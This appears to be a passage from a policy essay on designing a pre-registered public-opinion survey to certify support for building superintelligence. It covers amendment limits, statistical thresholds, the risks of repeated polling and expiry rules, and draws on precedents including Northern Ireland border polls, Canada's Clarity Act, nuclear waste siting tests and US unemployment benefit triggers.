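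That freedom suits research, where readers can weigh a changed analysis for themselves and later studies can correct it, but not a decision to end a prohibition. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (2025) explains that researchers often report an unplanned estimate only because the planned one disappointed them, and that the usual error rates no longer hold for an estimate chosen this way. If the registered result were 55% of all respondents, a company might instead emphasize that support was 65% among people with an opinion. The paper proposes corrections for such estimates, but it would be simpler to give unplanned estimates no role in the declaration.

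Organisers also need to be able to disclose changes to the protocol without every change counting against them, or they would have a reason to hide changes. In the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of researchers who had never pre-registered a study worried that deviations would damage their credibility, and 17% of those who had pre-registered one said that this had happened to them.

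### An amendment rule that ends before the results

The organisers could allow amendments freely at first and stop them before anyone knows the result. *Benchmark Contamination* used a simple version of this approach, letting its researchers change their coding rules after a pilot if they raised the version number, logged the reason and recoded the pilot documents. It listed each amendment with its date. A support survey needs stricter limits because its organisers have more to gain from a late change.

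| Stage | What may change | Who must agree |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first letter goes out | Anything, with a new version number, date and reason | The reviewers who approved the protocol |
| From the first letter until the answers are unsealed | Nothing in the question, estimate or decision rule. The reviewers may extend fieldwork or void the survey, on grounds listed in the protocol. | The same reviewers, who have not seen any answers to the support questions |
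| After unsealing | Nothing. Analysts may publish extra results, labelled as unplanned, but these can't affect the declaration. | Nobody can authorise a change |

To enforce this, the firms would send the answers to the support questions to a separate custodian and everything else to the analysts. The analysts can calculate weights, remove duplicates and count interviews without knowing who supports superintelligence. The custodian would release the answers only after the analysts had finished that work and published a record of it. The registered program could then calculate the result within minutes.

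A public registry can show whether anyone changed the documents. The AEA RCT Registry (2025) keeps the old and new contents of each entry, the dates of the changes, and a digital fingerprint of each uploaded file, which is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. One entry shows that researchers added an analysis plan late, in December 2025, nearly two years after the previous version. In a certification, the custodian could refuse to release the answers if the fingerprint of the analysis program didn't match the registered one.

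Even if the answers were sealed, tracking polls would continue during fieldwork. If they showed 62% support, both sides could guess the result and lobby for or against a change. So the rule shouldn't depend only on reviewers not knowing the result. During fieldwork, reviewers could choose only between continuing, extending and voiding, and the protocol would list the grounds for each.

The grounds for voiding should be as measurable as possible. One could be a gap between the two firms in the share of completed interviews that fail identity checks. Another could be that more than, say, a quarter of respondents said AI like this already exists while scientists said it doesn't. That would mean the description had failed, and the reviewers could establish this without seeing any answers about support. A major accident is harder to define in advance, so the reviewers would have to judge it, within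 perhaps 14 days of the event.

Opponents of superintelligence might look for grounds to void every survey that seemed likely to succeed, because the prohibition would then stay in force. Supporters might be tempted to void a survey that was going badly, to get another chance. The protocol could limit both by allowing only one voided survey per attempt and fixing when its replacement would start. If the replacement also ran into trouble, its organisers would have to finish it and publish the result along with a description of the problems, and the declaration would be that the public had not been shown to support building superintelligence.

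## When a result meets the threshold, and how often to poll

Suppose 61% of respondents in a well-run survey favour building superintelligence, against an illustrative threshold of 60%. The survey could easily be wrong by more than one point, so the organisers have to decide beforehand what result meets the threshold. They also have to decide how often anyone may run the survey, since one that fails by a little may pass by luck the next time.

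### Three rules for one survey

The survey in the earlier example, with 2,000 respondents and a design effect of 1.5, has a standard error of 1.34 points. Under a plain rule, it passes if the estimate exceeds 60%, so 60.1% is enough.

Under a margin rule, the lower limit of the confidence range has to exceed 60%. A one-sided 95% limit is enough, because the certifier only needs to guard against true support being lower than the estimate. This limit is 1.645 standard errors below the estimate. With a standard error of 1.34 points, that is 2.2 points, so the estimate has to exceed 62.2%. The example protocol used the lower end of the usual two-sided range, which is 1.96 standard errors below the estimate. This is slightly stricter and would require 62.6% from a survey of this size.

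A total-error rule also allows for errors not due to chance, which are typically about 3 points if election polls are a guide. If these errors are unrelated to the error from chance, the two combine as √(1.34² + 3²), or 3.29 points. The allowance is then 1.645 × 3.29, or 5.4 points, and the estimate has to exceed 65.4%.

A bigger sample does little to lower that figure. With ten times as many respondents, the margin rule would require 60.7% instead of 62.2%, but the total-error rule would still require 65.0%. Halving the other errors to 1.5 points, perhaps through better recruitment, would lower the total-error requirement to 63.3% with the original 2,000 respondents.

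The next table gives the chance that a survey passes at different levels of true support, if its typical error really is 3.29 points.

| True support | Plain rule (above 60%) | Margin rule (above 62.2%) | Total-error rule (above 65.4%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 27% | 10% | 1% |
| 60% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 62% | 73% | 48% | 15% |
| 65% | 94% | 80% | 45% |
| 70% | Over 99% | 99% | 92% |

If true support is exactly 60%, a survey should pass the margin rule only 5% of the time. Here it passes 25% of the time, because the rule leaves out most of the error. The total-error rule keeps the rate at 5%, but a survey will fail it more than half the time when true support is 65%.

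### Choosing between two mistakes

A certifier can declare support that doesn't exist or miss support that does. Stricter rules make the first mistake rarer and the second more common, and only a more accurate survey reduces both.

Engineers face the same choice when they check a part against its specification with an imperfect gauge. In their guide to measurement uncertainty, ISO/IEC (2012) call the risk of accepting a bad part the consumer's risk and the risk of rejecting a good one the producer's risk. A factory can protect its customers by accepting only parts that measure inside the limit by some margin, called a guard band. The total-error rule has a guard band of 5.4 points, and the band's width depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other.

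Suppose a false pass does *k* times as much harm as a miss. The certifier should then declare support only if the chance that it truly exceeds the threshold is greater than *k*/(*k* + 1). If both mistakes are equally bad, that chance is 50% and the plain rule is correct. A 95% limit treats a false pass as 19 times as bad. If it were 99 times as bad, the survey would need an estimate of 67.6%. (This assumes that the certifier has no other evidence about support, such as years of tracking polls.)

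People who fear that superintelligence could escape human control would set *k* far above 19, while people who expect it to cure cancer soon would set it lower. Statisticians can't settle that disagreement, but they can turn an agreed value of *k* into a rule, which makes it harder for either side to hide its preference in a technical choice.

The outcome also depends on the default. If companies could build superintelligence until a survey showed that support was too low, stopping them would require an upper limit below 60%, and therefore an estimate below 54.6%. Any result between 54.6% and 65.4% would leave the default in place, whether that was prohibition or permission.

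Requiring a pass on two questions, one on ending the prohibition and one on building, needs no further adjustment, because if true support on either question is at or below 60%, the chance of passing both is still at most 5%. The requirement does make it more likely that sufficient support will be missed, especially if many countries have to pass separately. If each of the 27 EU countries had a 90% chance of passing and their errors were unrelated, the chance of all 27 passing would be only about 6%.

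### Twelve chances to pass

Suppose the organisers run the survey every quarter for three years, each time with a new sample, and one pass is enough. If true support stays at exactly 60% and random sampling is the only source of error, each reading has a 5% chance of passing the margin rule. The chance that all twelve fail is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the chance of at least one false pass is 46%. After ten years of quarterly readings, it would be 87%.

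The problem is most serious when opinion is close to the threshold. At 58% support, a single reading has about a 0.1% chance of passing, and the chance that at least one of twelve readings passes is still only about 1%.

The organisers can require two consecutive passes, test a rolling average of the last three readings, or use a sequential test. In a sequential test, they set the total chance of error they will accept and divide it among the planned readings. If they divide 5% equally among twelve readings, each reading gets about 0.42%, and its estimate has to exceed 63.5% to pass.

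| Rule over twelve readings | Chance of a false pass if true support is 60% | The same chance if every reading is 3 points too high |
|---|---|---|
| One reading above 62.2% | 46% | Over 99% |
| Two consecutive readings above 62.2% | 2.6% | Over 99% |
| Average of three readings above 62.2% | About 2% | Over 99% |
| Average of three readings above 61.3% | About 30% | Over 99% |
| Sequential test, one reading above 63.5% | 5% | Over 99% |

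Using a rolling average of three readings removes most of the risk of a false pass only if the bar stays at the level set for a single reading. The average has a smaller standard error, 0.77 points, so analysts could argue for lowering the bar to 61.3%. Twelve readings would then produce ten overlapping averages, each with a 5% chance of a false pass.

Requiring consecutive passes is the easiest rule to explain to the public, but it delays a deserved certification. If true support is 63%, one reading passes about 72% of the time, and two given readings both pass about 52% of the time. Sequential tests are harder to explain but work for an open-ended series of readings. The organisers could allow a 2.5% chance of error on the first reading and 1.25% on the second, halving it each time so that the total never exceeds 5%. The estimate would have to exceed 62.6% on the first attempt, 64.0% on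 the fifth and 65.2% on the tenth, which would also discourage a company from repeating the poll until it passes.

None of these methods helps with an error that all the waves share. If the question or the sample adds 3 points every time, 60% support looks like 63%, and repeating the poll makes a false pass almost certain.

Vaccination surveys show how persistent such an error can be. From May to September 2021, two surveys in India produced weekly estimates of how many adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compared the estimates with official figures and found that both surveys were too high throughout. The error averaged 37% in a survey with a median of 25,000 respondents and 14% in a better-designed one with 2,700.

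Different survey teams can share an error too. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with the official vaccination rate for adults under 60. Twenty-nine missed it by more than chance could explain, and 24 of those were too high. The median error across all 34 was 9.8 points. People may be more prone to falsely claim they have had a vaccine than to misstate an opinion about AI, so this figure doesn't apply directly to AI polls. But an allowance of 3 points looks small by comparison.

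### A trigger already in American law

The United States already has a law under which survey results switch a policy on and off. Unemployed people in most states can claim benefits for up to 26 weeks. When a state's unemployment is high enough, the Extended Benefits programme adds up to 13 weeks, or 20 in a severe downturn. Every state must use a trigger based on counts of benefit claims, but that trigger did not switch on in many states during the early 1990s recession. In 1992 Congress therefore let states add a second trigger, based on the unemployment rate that the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimates from sampled data.

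The Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016) describes the survey-based trigger for extending unemployment benefits. A state's seasonally adjusted unemployment rate, averaged over the latest three months with data for all states, must be at least 6.5%. That average must also be at least 110% of the average for the same months in at least one of the two previous years. The longer extension applies if the average is at least 8% and passes the same comparison.

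The averaging keeps one odd month from triggering payments. If a state's rate went from 6.1% to 7.0% and back to 6.1%, the average would be 6.4% and payments wouldn't start. The comparison with earlier years directs the money to states where unemployment is both high and rising. But benefits can also stop when unemployment is high but steady, because after two bad years the current rate no longer counts as an increase. A certifier could similarly require that support be above the threshold and not have fallen since the previous reading by more than chance could explain.

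The programme switches off when either condition fails. Under the regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Extended Benefit Periods*, payments begin in the third week after the week in which a state qualifies and end three weeks after the first week in which it doesn't. The programme must then stay on or off for at least 13 weeks, so a rate hovering around 6.5% can't start and stop payments every month. When the period ends, people partway through their extra weeks lose the rest immediately, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*.

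The department acknowledges that these unemployment rates are "imprecise due to sampling error" but still applies the plain rule, comparing the average directly with 6.5%. That is reasonable for unemployment benefits, because a mistake costs either taxpayers or workers a few months of payments and can be corrected after later readings, whereas a false pass on superintelligence might not be correctable.

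Even the rounding rule can decide the result. Suppose a state's average was 6.8%, up from 6.2% in both earlier years, a ratio of 109.7%. The department used to drop the digits after the decimal point, which gave 109% and no payments. Since 2011 it has rounded to the nearest whole percentage, which gives 110% and starts payments. A certification protocol would have to specify whether 62.16% counts as 62.2%.

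The older trigger, based on benefit claims, shows that averaging cannot correct a faulty definition. It uses a 13-week average and has no sampling error, because states count every claim. But the count leaves out people who have moved on to an extension programme, so the official rate fell as unemployment dragged on during the pandemic and people moved to those programmes. Bell, Hedin and colleagues (2021), in *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, found that this had ended Extended Benefits in 33 states and territories since autumn 2020. In Minnesota the official rate was 4.80%, just under the 5% trigger, while 7.41% of workers were still claiming some benefit.

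A trigger also needs data to arrive. During the 2025 federal shutdown, the government didn't run the October round of its monthly household survey and couldn't ask the questions later. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey* reports that the bureau therefore has no October figure and no reliable estimate for the fourth quarter. State rates for October are also missing, according to California EDD's *Federal Shutdown’s Aftermath Further Delays California Labor Market Data Reporting*. The law refers to the latest three months with published data, which can be read as skipping the missing month. A certification that relied on a rolling average should state that missing waves are skipped, since a government that disliked the trend could otherwise block certification by cancelling a wave.

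Only 11 states had the survey-based trigger for Extended Benefits at the start of 2009. The number rose to 38 after the federal government took over the full cost that year, and the 28 states that joined from then on adopted the trigger only for as long as the federal money lasted. According to the Congressional Research Service, as of July 2026 no state had been able to pay Extended Benefits for any week of unemployment since April 2022. If a government could likewise adopt or drop the rule for superintelligence as it pleased, it could choose the rule that gave the result it wanted.

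### A calendar, a request or an event

The deciding survey on superintelligence could take place on fixed dates, when somebody asks for it, or after a defined event.

If surveys follow a fixed calendar, say every second spring, nobody can time one to get the result they want. However, campaigners on both sides would know the dates and could buy advertising for the weeks when the letters arrive. The organisers could limit this by drawing the starting week at random from a six-month window and keeping it secret until fieldwork begins. A fixed calendar is also wasteful if nothing has changed, and slow to respond if a major scientific finding comes out a month after a survey closes.

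Letting developers request the survey avoids pointless readings, but they would ask when tracking polls looked good. Opinion can move quickly enough to make this worthwhile. In late May 2020, 63% of Americans said they were very or somewhat likely to get a COVID-19 vaccine as soon as one was available. By October the share was 47%, and in November it was 54%, according to *Understanding the Impact of General Vaccine Attitudes*, which reports six national surveys with 6,185 participants in all. If a vaccination programme had required 60% support and its backers had been able to choose the month, they could have passed the plain rule in May and failed by 13 points in October. (Only 34% were "very likely" even in May.)

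An event can set the survey date instead. The natural one is a formal finding that the scientific condition has been met, since many people's support depends on that condition. The event needs an exact definition, or companies will claim that reassuring papers qualify. The survey should start several months after the event, because opinion in the weeks after a dramatic announcement may be a poor guide to what people will think once they have heard the objections.

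Frequent testing would tire people out, though it would probably affect respondents least. The government's monthly employment survey interviews each household for four months, pauses for eight, and then interviews it for four more. By contrast, a support survey that writes to 30,000 new addresses each time would reach about one American household in 4,000, so hardly anyone would have to answer twice. The greater danger is fatigue among the journalists, volunteers and voters who follow the issue. A well-funded company can campaign before every survey for a decade, but a citizens' group may only have the resources to do so twice.

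It seems best to hold the first deciding survey about six months after the scientific condition is met, and any later ones on a fixed calendar. Tracking polls could continue throughout, but their results could not trigger a decision.

### The gap after a failed test

A minimum gap after a failed test limits the number of attempts. If true support stayed at exactly 60% and each test had a 5% error rate, yearly tests over a decade would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false pass. Testing every two years would lower that to 23%. Northern Ireland's law on referendums about leaving the United Kingdom requires at least seven years between referendums.

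A gap does harm if the public really does change its mind. The 13-week rule for Extended Benefits has drawn this objection, because a state whose economy worsens again soon after payments stop has to wait. Senator Michael Bennet's *UI Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025* proposed lowering the trigger to 5.5%, and would also abolish the compulsory 13 weeks off, according to Senator Bennet's office (2025). The objection is strong for unemployment benefits because jobless workers who miss out on payments suffer at once. It is weaker for superintelligence, unless one believes that a two-year delay would cause many deaths by slowing medical research.

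The gap between polls should apply to the question, not the applicant. Otherwise one company could fail in March and a competitor could ask the same public the same question in April. The gap should also apply however narrow the failure was, because luck can most easily turn a near miss into a pass. Supporters will still see an estimate of 65% against a requirement of 65.4% as a good reason to try again soon.

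### Expiry and withdrawal

A pass records what people thought during a few weeks, so it should expire. Support that had just cleared the total-error rule at 65.4% would drop below half if it fell by 16 points, as vaccination intentions did in 2020. An expiry date one or two years after the survey would at least stop a company from using a decade-old pass. The pass should also lapse early if scientists withdraw their finding, because respondents answered on the understanding that it was true.

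Developers would object that a project of this size takes years and that nobody will finance it on a one-year permit. A government could partly address this by letting the pass cover any work that starts before it expires, with further surveys while the work continues. It would then need to define "starts" so that renting an office doesn't count. The definition could be, for example, the first training run above a certain size.

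Once a project has permission, later surveys could be required to show either that support still meets the threshold or that it has fallen below it. If the project had to pass the total-error rule again to continue, it would fail more than half the time even with public support steady at 65%, provided the errors in each survey are unrelated. If the same errors recur, a project that passed once is more likely to pass again. The alternative is to withdraw permission only when a survey shows that support has fallen below the threshold, which means an estimate under 54.6%. The gap between 65.4% to start and 54.6% to stop would make permission less likely to switch on and off with small changes in the estimates.

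That arrangement moves the burden of proof to opponents once work has begun, which supporters of the statement may find hard to accept. If actual support fell to 57%, a survey would detect the drop only about a quarter of the time. A government could choose a stopping point between the two, such as an estimate below 60%, and accept that it will sometimes halt a project the public still supports. Halting by mistake is expensive, but the government can reverse it as long as superintelligence doesn't yet exist. It may not be able to reverse a mistaken decision to continue.

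Extended Benefits end for everyone at once, and if public support for superintelligence were withdrawn, work on it would probably need to stop just as abruptly. If projects already under way could continue, companies would start them before the next survey. A fixed survey date could still encourage companies to hurry, since a developer that expected support to fall would try to finish before the survey. Requiring a survey at each stage of the work would remove that incentive, because a company that reached a stage early would have to wait for the result before continuing.

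While a model is still in development, a government can order the company to stop training it and to lock away or delete what it has built so far. Once superintelligence exists, and especially once copies have spread, a survey showing that the public has changed its mind may come too late to have any effect. The last survey that could matter is therefore the one before the final stage of development, so the strictest rule makes most sense for that survey.

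## Earlier cases in which public support had to be shown

Governments and scientists have made several large decisions depend on public support, including decisions on secession, burying nuclear waste and changing the genes of human embryos. Of the six cases below, only British policy on nuclear waste would let a survey be the deciding test of support, and nobody has yet used that part of the policy. The other cases rely on a referendum, politicians' judgement, or a test that nobody has defined.

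### Northern Ireland and a majority that "appears likely"

Northern Ireland is part of the United Kingdom. Unionists want it to stay there, and nationalists want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Under the Belfast Agreement of 1998, also called the Good Friday Agreement, Northern Ireland can join the Republic only if a majority votes for that in a referendum, known as a border poll, and the Republic also consents.

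The *Northern Ireland Act 1998* gives the Secretary of State for Northern Ireland, a British government minister, the power to call a border poll. The minister must call one if it "appears likely to him that a majority of those voting" would choose a united Ireland, and may call one otherwise. In both cases, at least seven years must have passed since the last border poll, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the order.

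The power and the duty rest on different judgements, as the Court of Appeal in Northern Ireland explained in *Raymond McCord’s Application* (2020). The minister can use the power if he thinks a poll would serve the public interest. The duty depends only on how people would probably vote, and it applies even if he thinks a poll would do harm. Politicians tend to confuse the two. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, said in August that a border poll was "off the table". A government can decline to use the power, but it can't rule out the duty in advance, as Nyatanga (2026) argues in *‘Off the Table’?*. Burnham's Secretary of State, Chris Bryant, had summed up the criteria as whether the minister "thinks that it's the right time" (The Journal, *Andy Burnham’s new man in Belfast*), which describes only the power.

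Raymond McCord, who campaigns for victims of the conflict in Northern Ireland, asked the courts to make the minister publish a policy on when he would call a poll. McCord argued that the public was entitled to transparency, and that nobody can predict the result without knowing who may vote, for example whether 16-year-olds or people born in Northern Ireland but living elsewhere are included. The High Court rejected his case in 2018, and the Court of Appeal did the same in 2020. The appeal judges thought that a strict policy would keep a minister from responding to unpredictable events, while a flexible one would merely repeat the Act. They also held that the minister's judgement is political and not "driven solely by opinion poll evidence". He may consider social attitudes, taxes and prosperity on both sides of the border, and the effects of Brexit.

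A pre-registered protocol would take away this freedom. In Northern Ireland the freedom does limited harm, because the minister's finding leads only to a vote, and voters can correct him if he has misread them. If a certifier's declaration ended the prohibition on superintelligence with no later vote, voters would have no such chance to correct a mistake.

Courts could intervene if a minister abused his position. Green (2024), in *A close look at the law and policy*, expects that after a long run of nationalist majorities in elections, refusing to call a poll would become so unreasonable that a court could declare it unlawful, although judges would be very reluctant to intervene. He also thinks a court could cancel a snap poll that the government called hoping to win and so block another for seven years. The Court of Appeal likewise said that a minister who called a poll solely for that purpose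 would not be acting impartially. Opponents of building superintelligence could abuse a minimum gap between surveys in the same way, by pressing for an early survey that they expected to fail so that the waiting period began before the public had heard the case for building.

### Which evidence the minister can use

A working group of 12 academics at University College London's Constitution Unit (2021) listed six kinds of evidence that a Secretary of State might use: votes cast in elections, seats won, surveys and opinion polls, a vote in the Northern Ireland Assembly, qualitative evidence, and demographic data. The group thought demographic data could provide only context, and it warned against using qualitative evidence to override strong quantitative evidence. It thought the weight of each kind could not be fixed in the abstract, but suggested that an independent panel of experts could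 review the evidence.

Different kinds of evidence can conflict. At the 2024 general election, nationalists won half of Northern Ireland's 18 seats in the British Parliament, but unionist parties together won more votes than nationalist parties, according to The Irish Times' *How would a Border poll on Irish unity get called* (2026). Neither side won a majority of the votes, because many people chose parties that take no position on Irish unity.

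Survey results on Irish unity also differ. Melaugh's *Unification* lists several polls, including the 2024 result of the Northern Ireland Life and Times survey, which academics run every year. *Majority on the island in favour of Irish unity* (Ní Aodha, 2026) reports an online poll by Amárach Research for European Movement Ireland, which promotes links with the EU. *Just four percentage points between both sides of unity debate*, in The Journal, reports the newest result, from the Belfast firm LucidTalk. *When is the time to trigger a Border poll?* (The Irish Times, 2026) gives an average of polls over three years.

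| Survey | Respondents in Northern Ireland | United Ireland | Stay in the UK | No choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life and Times, 2024 | 1,199 | 36% | 42% | 11% don't know, 5% wouldn't vote |
| Amárach, March 2026 | 1,200 | 63% | 29% | 8% |
| LucidTalk, October 2026 | 3,989 | 42% | 46% | 12% |
| Three-year average of polls, to autumn 2026 | Several surveys | 35% | 48% | 17% |

Amárach's result is out of line with other polls. About six weeks later, another online survey found a majority for staying in the UK, according to the University of Liverpool's *Northern Ireland public opinion survey shows majority wish to remain in UK* (2026). Amárach had asked about a united Ireland "in the EU", which may have attracted people who regret Brexit. Slugger O'Toole's *What should we make of the latest Irish Unity poll?* (2026) doubts that these words could matter so much, and points out that the published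 method doesn't show whether the sample was balanced by religious background or past vote. It also notes that one poll in 20 falls outside its margin of error. But such polls usually miss by only a little more than the margin, which is about 2.7 points for 1,200 people, so chance would almost never produce an error of 20 points. The wording or the sample must account for most of the gap.

Even a single survey can give conflicting results. According to the Institute for Government's *Irish reunification*, 33% of people preferred reunification by 2025 and 32% preferred devolved government within the UK. These figures don't establish that more people favour reunification than staying in the UK, because the 32% leaves out those who would remain under direct rule from London. ARK (2025), the research centre behind the Life and Times survey, lists direct rule as a separate answer. It also warns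 against drawing strong conclusions from the question about voting in a referendum, because the results differ so much from answers to other questions in the same survey.

### Hilary Benn's judgement in 2025

Hilary Benn, who was Secretary of State for Northern Ireland until July 2026, said in 2025 that he saw no evidence that a majority would vote for a united Ireland. Polls supported him, with staying in the UK ahead by 6 points in the 2024 Life and Times survey and by 7 points in LucidTalk's October 2025 poll. But he gave no figure that would have changed his mind. In October 2025 Naomi Long, leader of the Alliance Party, which takes no side on unity, asked for more clarity about the conditions for holding a vote.

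The question is becoming harder for his successor because the lead for staying in the UK is only 4 points in LucidTalk's latest poll. When two shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ come from the same sample of *n* people, the 95% margin of error on the gap between them is 1.96 × √((*p*₁ + *p*₂ − (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²)/*n*). Here it is about 2.9 points before weighting, so the lead is probably real. More than two thirds of the undecided would have to choose a united Ireland to overturn it. Katy Hayward, a sociologist who was in the working group, told The Irish Times that many undecided people lean towards staying in the UK when pressed.

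Experts disagree on how large a majority would make the result "likely". Bill White, LucidTalk's director, thinks one could argue that polls would have to show well over 50% for unity, partly because opinion can change so much during a campaign. He says support for Scottish independence rose from 25% to 45% during the campaign before the 2014 referendum. The Constitution Unit thinks a slender majority would be enough, and that a higher threshold in the referendum itself would break the agreement by favouring the status quo. Hayward thinks it is unfair to let a minority keep the status quo. That objection is weaker against a high threshold for superintelligence, because the *Statement on Superintelligence* deliberately favours the status quo.

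Northern Ireland has held one border poll, in 1973, under an earlier law. The vote was 591,820 to 6,463 for staying in the UK. The share in favour reached 99% because nationalists boycotted a contest they knew they would lose, and turnout was 58%. A survey on superintelligence could be distorted in the same way if people who distrust AI companies refuse to take part.

### Canada and the meaning of a clear majority

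Canada's Parliament passed the Clarity Act in 2000 in response to Quebec's 1995 referendum on sovereignty. The provincial government had asked voters whether Quebec should become sovereign once it had formally offered Canada a new economic and political partnership. The No side won by 50.6% to 49.4%. Federal politicians complained that some Yes voters might have expected to remain Canadian in some form.

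The Supreme Court of Canada ruled in 1998 that Quebec had no right to secede on its own authority, but that the rest of Canada would have to negotiate if a clear majority in Quebec voted for secession on a clear question. The judges left it to politicians to decide what "clear" meant.

The Clarity Act gives that decision to the House of Commons and divides it into two steps. First, when a province publishes a referendum question on secession, the House has 30 days to decide whether the question is clear, or longer if a general election intervenes. The House can't accept a question that asks only for a mandate to negotiate, as Quebec's did in 1980, or one that obscures secession by adding other possibilities, such as the partnership with Canada in Quebec's 1995 question.

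In the second step, after a vote for secession, the House decides whether the majority is clear, considering its size, the turnout and anything else it finds relevant. At both steps it must take account of the views of others, including the parties in the province's legislature and Indigenous peoples. If either answer is no, the federal government may not negotiate. Secession would still require a constitutional amendment even if both answers were yes.

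Quebec's National Assembly responded with a law the same year. It provides that 50% of the valid votes plus one is enough, and that no other parliament can limit the right of Quebecers to decide their future. Quebec's courts upheld the law in 2018 and 2021, though they read it as staying within the Canadian constitution. Quebec's objection is partly that the House of Commons judges whether Quebecers have spoken clearly. Quebec had 75 of the 301 seats in 2000, so members from the rest of Canada could outvote its own.

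The other part of the objection is that the act sets no required majority. Stéphane Dion, the minister responsible for the act, defended this by arguing that people can only judge a majority in its circumstances. This has some merit, since 53% on a turnout of 90% means more than 53% on a turnout of 40%. But a formula set before the vote could account for turnout. As the law stands, members could see a result of 54% and then decide that 55% was needed. Before Montenegro voted on leaving its union with Serbia in 2006, the EU insisted on 55% support and a turnout of at least half. Independence won 55.5%, and Serbia accepted the result despite the narrow margin over the threshold.

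Quebec hasn't held a referendum on secession since 1995, so the House has never had to judge a Quebec question or majority under the act. The act's first step would suit a certification well, because it settles the wording before anyone knows the result. The second step, however, leaves the threshold open until after the result is known.

### Britain's Test of Public Support

The British government plans to bury its most hazardous radioactive waste in a geological disposal facility, a set of vaults deep underground. Nuclear Waste Services, the body responsible, can't apply for permission to build one until the local community has passed a Test of Public Support. Drilling boreholes to study the rock doesn't require the test.

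The main local councils decide whether and when to hold a test of public support. A community partnership, which includes the councils, other local people and Nuclear Waste Services, decides how to hold it. Nuclear Waste Services' *What is a Test of Public Support?* lists three methods (a local referendum, a formal consultation or statistically representative polling) and allows for new ones. The test should be "fair and robust", but the guidance doesn't give a percentage that would count as support.

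The methods could easily give different results. A referendum counts only the people who vote, a consultation attracts people with strong views, and a poll is meant to represent the whole population. The partnership can choose its method after years of surveys have shown which way opinion leans, so it would be safer to fix the method and the threshold at the start.

Only residents on the electoral roll in the "potential host community" can take part. The community consists of the wards that contain the facility, its transport links to the nearest port, railhead or main road, and its direct physical effects. People in other wards can't take part, even if they worry about the facility's effect on the district's reputation.

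Each community gets one test. A negative result ends the search there. After a positive result, the community can no longer withdraw, and residents who change their minds can only object through the usual planning process, although regulators and planners still have to approve the project. Testing only once removes the risk that repeated surveys will eventually produce a false pass, but it also makes control over the timing more valuable.

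### West Cumbria in 2012 and 2013

An earlier British search for a radioactive waste repository site shows that a favourable poll may settle little. In spring 2012 Ipsos MORI telephoned 3,000 residents of Cumbria, the county in north-west England where most of the country's radioactive waste is already stored. The poll asked whether the boroughs of Copeland and Allerdale should take part in the search without committing to accept a facility. World Nuclear News' *Cumbrians back repository site search* (2012) gives the results.

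| Area (1,000 interviews each) | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Copeland | 68% | 22% |
| Allerdale | 51% | 37% |
| Rest of Cumbria | 50% | 35% |

Across the whole county, 53% were in favour and about a third were against. The plain average of the three areas is 56%, but Copeland has far fewer people than the rest of the county, so its higher support counted for less in the total. Copeland would have easily passed a 60% threshold. In Allerdale the margin of error was about 3 points, so the poll didn't establish that a majority was in favour.

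In January 2013 the leaders of both boroughs wanted to continue, but the process also needed the county's agreement, and Cumbria County Council's cabinet voted against continuing. The councillors doubted that the local geology was suitable and that the government would honour a right to withdraw that wasn't yet in law. They also feared for the Lake District's reputation. The vote ended the search in Cumbria, although more residents had favoured it than opposed it in every area polled.

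The poll had never been binding, and public support was only one of the things the councils had to consider, though supporters of the facility could fairly complain that the county overruled public opinion. The poll couldn't settle the dispute, which was about which council could speak for the people affected. The government later rewrote its policy and made the Test of Public Support part of it in 2018.

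### A parish ballot against a sample survey

The new search returned to the same coast. Nuclear Waste Services pays the polling firm Yonder to survey residents of the Mid Copeland and South Copeland search areas. In 2023 Whicham Parish Council, in South Copeland, ran its own postal poll, in which 15% were in favour and 77% against. The Nuclear Free Local Authorities, a group of councils opposed to nuclear power, called for more polls like it in a statement that RNA News reprinted as *Nuclear industry wedded to continuing limited GDF surveys despite high cost*.

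The group objected that Yonder had interviewed only 182 people in Mid Copeland and 187 in South Copeland, or 3.9% and 2.3% of the voters. It also compared the £88 spent per interview with 58 pence per reply in Whicham. The percentage of voters is the wrong measure, because the precision of a random sample depends almost entirely on the number of people in it. Even so, 187 interviews give a margin of error of about 7 points, which is too wide for a deciding test unless opinion is very lopsided.

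Nuclear Waste Services answered that people choose whether to return a postal ballot, so those with strong feelings may be overrepresented. This is a sound general objection, but it can't account for the opposition in Whicham. The council reported 251 replies from 400 parishioners, though its percentages fit 231 replies, with 35 in favour and 177 against. If the other 169 people all took a side, at least 156 would have to be in favour for supporters to outnumber opponents. A more serious limit is that residents of this one parish may not think like the rest of South Copeland.

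No community has yet taken the Test of Public Support. Councillors have so far stopped searches for a site without asking all residents to decide. One search, in Lincolnshire, ended in 2025 when the councils withdrew.

### Ignace, Ontario

Canada's Nuclear Waste Management Organization, which the nuclear power companies set up and fund, wanted a "compelling demonstration of willingness" from any community that would host its waste site. It let each community choose how to show this. Ignace, a township of about 1,200 people in north-western Ontario, held a vote in April 2024, and 495 of the 640 people who took part (77%) voted yes. The vote didn't bind the council, which considered it together with a consultants' report on local opinion and formally declared the township willing in July.

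South Bruce, a farming community in southern Ontario, was the other candidate. In its referendum that October, 1,604 people voted in favour and 1,526 against. The 78-vote majority was valid, but a sample survey could hardly have detected it, and it would have been difficult to call 51% a "compelling" result. In November, Wabigoon Lake Ojibway Nation, whose traditional territory includes the site near Ignace, also agreed to go ahead, and the organisation chose that site.

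The site is about 40 kilometres from Ignace, outside the town's boundaries. Other First Nations and towns in the region, some of them along the likely transport routes, had no vote that counted, and several First Nations objected. As in West Cumbria, the result could depend on where the boundary of the community was drawn.

Payments also make evidence of support harder to interpret. A month before its vote, Ignace signed an agreement worth about 170 million Canadian dollars if the project went ahead. The British government also promises a large investment in the community that hosts its facility. Compensation seems reasonable for people who accept a burden for a whole country. But a company could promise every citizen a share of the profits from superintelligence shortly before a survey, and the survey's organisers would have to decide whether to mention the offer in the question.

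### "Broad societal consensus" on editing embryos

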